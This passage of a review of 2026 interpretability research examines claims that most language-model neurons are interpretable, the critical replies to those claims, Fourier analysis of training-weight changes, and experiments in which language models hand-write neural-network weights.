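Cammarata contrasts the audit with two studies from 2023, one by Anthropic and one that he had started at OpenAI.

| Study | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | a small one-layer language model | the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 |
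| OpenAI, 2023 | an older language model | about 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

The three results measure different things. In Anthropic's study, a score of 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. OpenAI's project had a language model write an explanation for each neuron and scored the explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The 1.7% comes from that project's most generous measure, but even a neuron with a simple function fails if its explanation is badly written. In the 2026 audit, the raters decided whether a pole's activations had one main theme, a much easier standard to meet than accurate prediction.

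Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure. A neuron that responds positively to legal documents and negatively to recipes then counts as two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron.

The result also depends on which activations the raters look at. One neuron in the audit responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Raters who look only at its strongest activations will see it respond to one subject, while those who include the weak ones will see several related subjects. Similarly, strong activations of InceptionV1's curve neurons nearly always indicated curves, but weak ones often didn't. In samples that Cammarata had examined more closely, but which he describes as small, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

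Errors in the tools can also lower the figure. The Titanic neuron sometimes appeared to have an unrelated job because the audit's tool examined only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Raters must also decide whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages counts as one job or two. Cammarata therefore treats the 90% as a rough guide.

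Most neurons in current language models probably have a recognisable theme. But the models, tools and standards all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from better models. Applying the new audit to Anthropic's one-layer model, or the old rubric to Qwen3-32B, would help separate these causes.

### Testing neurons by removing and predicting them

A neuron can have a clear theme but little effect on the model. In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published a more technical companion study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few strong activations account for most of the effect and whether short descriptions can predict those activations.

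This model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The team set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at every token, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in its top or bottom 3%.

Bushnaq's warning about small-looking losses applies here too. If doubling a model's training compute lowers its loss by 5%, the 2.9% increase from removing weak neurons undoes a little more than half a doubling. Inserting one of the 2024 dictionaries, which is like cutting the compute to a tenth, undoes more than three doublings. This comparison is rough, and the dictionary is also meant to put the activations into a form that people can understand, while removing the weak neurons leaves the strong ones to be explained.

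To explain the strong ones, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation, even if the texts look different. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

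AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
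- **Writing new text.** Using the description, a model wrote passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, since a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from random text. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the model misclassifies 5% of both the passages where it fires and those where it doesn't, the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the flagged passages. The simulation result is more impressive because it depends on the exact activations and measures their effect on the model. However, it applies only where the neuron is strongly active, and it tests neurons one at a time, so errors could accumulate when many descriptions are used together.

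### How other researchers responded

Some early reactions were enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review quoted one researcher who called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another who called it the most important AI paper of the year. Potts told the magazine that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) presents Nanda as disputing the essay, but MIT Technology Review reported a milder view, that the work is interesting and doesn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

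*Media Monitor* also reports an objection from Jacob Hilton, who wrote *AlgZoo* and estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% figure, because Hilton's standard is much stricter. Naming what a neuron responds to is a smaller achievement than explaining how thousands of neurons produce an answer. Hilton's group wants to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, and hasn't yet managed that for a network with 432 parameters.

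The most detailed criticism came from a group that repeated the removal test on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's result, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

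| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model looks less sparse when every neuron is counted. The model has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. When its neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, it needed to keep 12% to stay within the same loss.

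The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, even an unremarkable neuron there will activate most strongly on numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

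These results weaken the claim that the model is sparse, but they don't test whether its neurons are understandable. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token, each with an obvious function, but the explanation of one prediction would still be enormous unless the behaviour depended on only a few of them. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful. The group also plans its own test of the 90% figure.

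testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work and asks what text it used. Interpretability is most needed when a model does something unexpected, so the reply suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens and patterns that appear for the first time in the prompt. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

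Superposition might exist in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained networks that are near full capacity, because the residual stream needs more compression and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile, and adds that another Goodfire method, which splits a network's weights into separate parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

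If Linsefors is right, the choice of unit should depend on the part of the network. Neurons would be the natural units in an MLP, while dictionaries or curves would still be necessary in the residual stream, where no operation singles out individual entries. This fits the best-supported cases fairly well. The language-model neurons that respond to ranges and remainders are in MLPs, and Claude's counting curve is in the residual stream. The argument is mostly theoretical, though, and the audits so far have examined only neurons.

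### Waves that dictionaries missed

Some structure may not appear in neurons, learned features or curves. In April 2026, Xu reported on three standard ways of interpreting the directions in which a transformer's attention weights changed most while it learned modular arithmetic.

The first approach was to look for a responsible attention head. The largest share of any direction in a single head was about 0.14, close to the 0.125 that an even spread over the eight heads would give. This comparison is fair only if the calculation combined the four matrices in each head. Xu's formula as written treats them separately, in which case an even spread would give 0.031. The second approach was to look for a simple change in the activations, but moving the weights along one direction changed the activations in about 40 of a possible 128 independent ways. The third was to use a sparse autoencoder, but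 its features showed no meaningful tendency to specialise together.

Using a Fourier transform, Xu found a wave in how the effect varied across the addition table. The other three methods did not reveal it because they divided it among too many heads and features.

This failure is narrower than it may seem, because Xu was interpreting changes in the weights during training, which an autoencoder trained on activations isn't designed to describe. The Fourier method also has limits. It requires measuring the effect on every pair of inputs, which is possible for the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 but not for ordinary text. It also works only if the researcher knows which waves to look for. No single set worked for *x*² + *y*², and combinations of the waves for addition and multiplication explained only 16% of the variation.

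Xu's directions suggest another way to choose the units of explanation, by grouping whatever changes together during training. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, proposes something similar, on the grounds that researchers don't yet have a clear definition of a circuit. Neither has turned the idea into a method for large models.

### Language models that write weights

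A large model has too many neurons, learned features or curves for people to examine one by one. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, and in late 2026 researchers began to test whether language models can work with weights directly. They called this weight-space programming, and in the original experiments frontier models read, wrote and edited the weights of small neural networks. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra built a network to play Go, let it play practice games, and changed its weights after analysing the games it lost.

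Toumbourou ran a stricter version with Claude Fable 5.2. Claude had to set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. It could write code to calculate them, but could not use fitting, regression or search. After each of up to 50 attempts, Claude received the network's loss, its accuracy and a table of which digits the network had confused, all measured on 10,000 training images.

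In the best of three runs, Claude started with line detectors at four angles and hand-drawn templates for the digits, which got 71% right. It later added detectors for loops and corners. It used 22 of its 50 attempts to measure the training images, and rebuilding the classifier from those measurements at step 31 raised the accuracy to 89%. The three runs finished at 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images, close to what ordinary training achieves after 50 updates. Setting the weights from measured frequencies is arguably a slow kind of fitting, but Claude still had to understand what each layer would do with those frequencies.

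Toumbourou points out that engineers built image classifiers this way in the 1990s, and finds something very similar in Astra's Go network. Claude's solution is therefore the opposite of the unusual algorithms that training tends to produce. Claude's networks are readable because it chose familiar parts and put each in a known place.

These experiments show that a language model can predict the behaviour of several thousand weights well enough to design a working network and correct its mistakes. This skill is useful for interpreting circuits, but writing a network from a plan is much easier than discovering the plan of a trained one. A model could easily recognise a line detector but miss addition by rotation if nobody had described it before. Goodfire's descriptions are better evidence that AI can interpret trained networks, because the team checked them against what the neurons did. A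 harder test would be to give a language model the weights of the 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number and ask it to predict, without running the network, which lists the network gets wrong.
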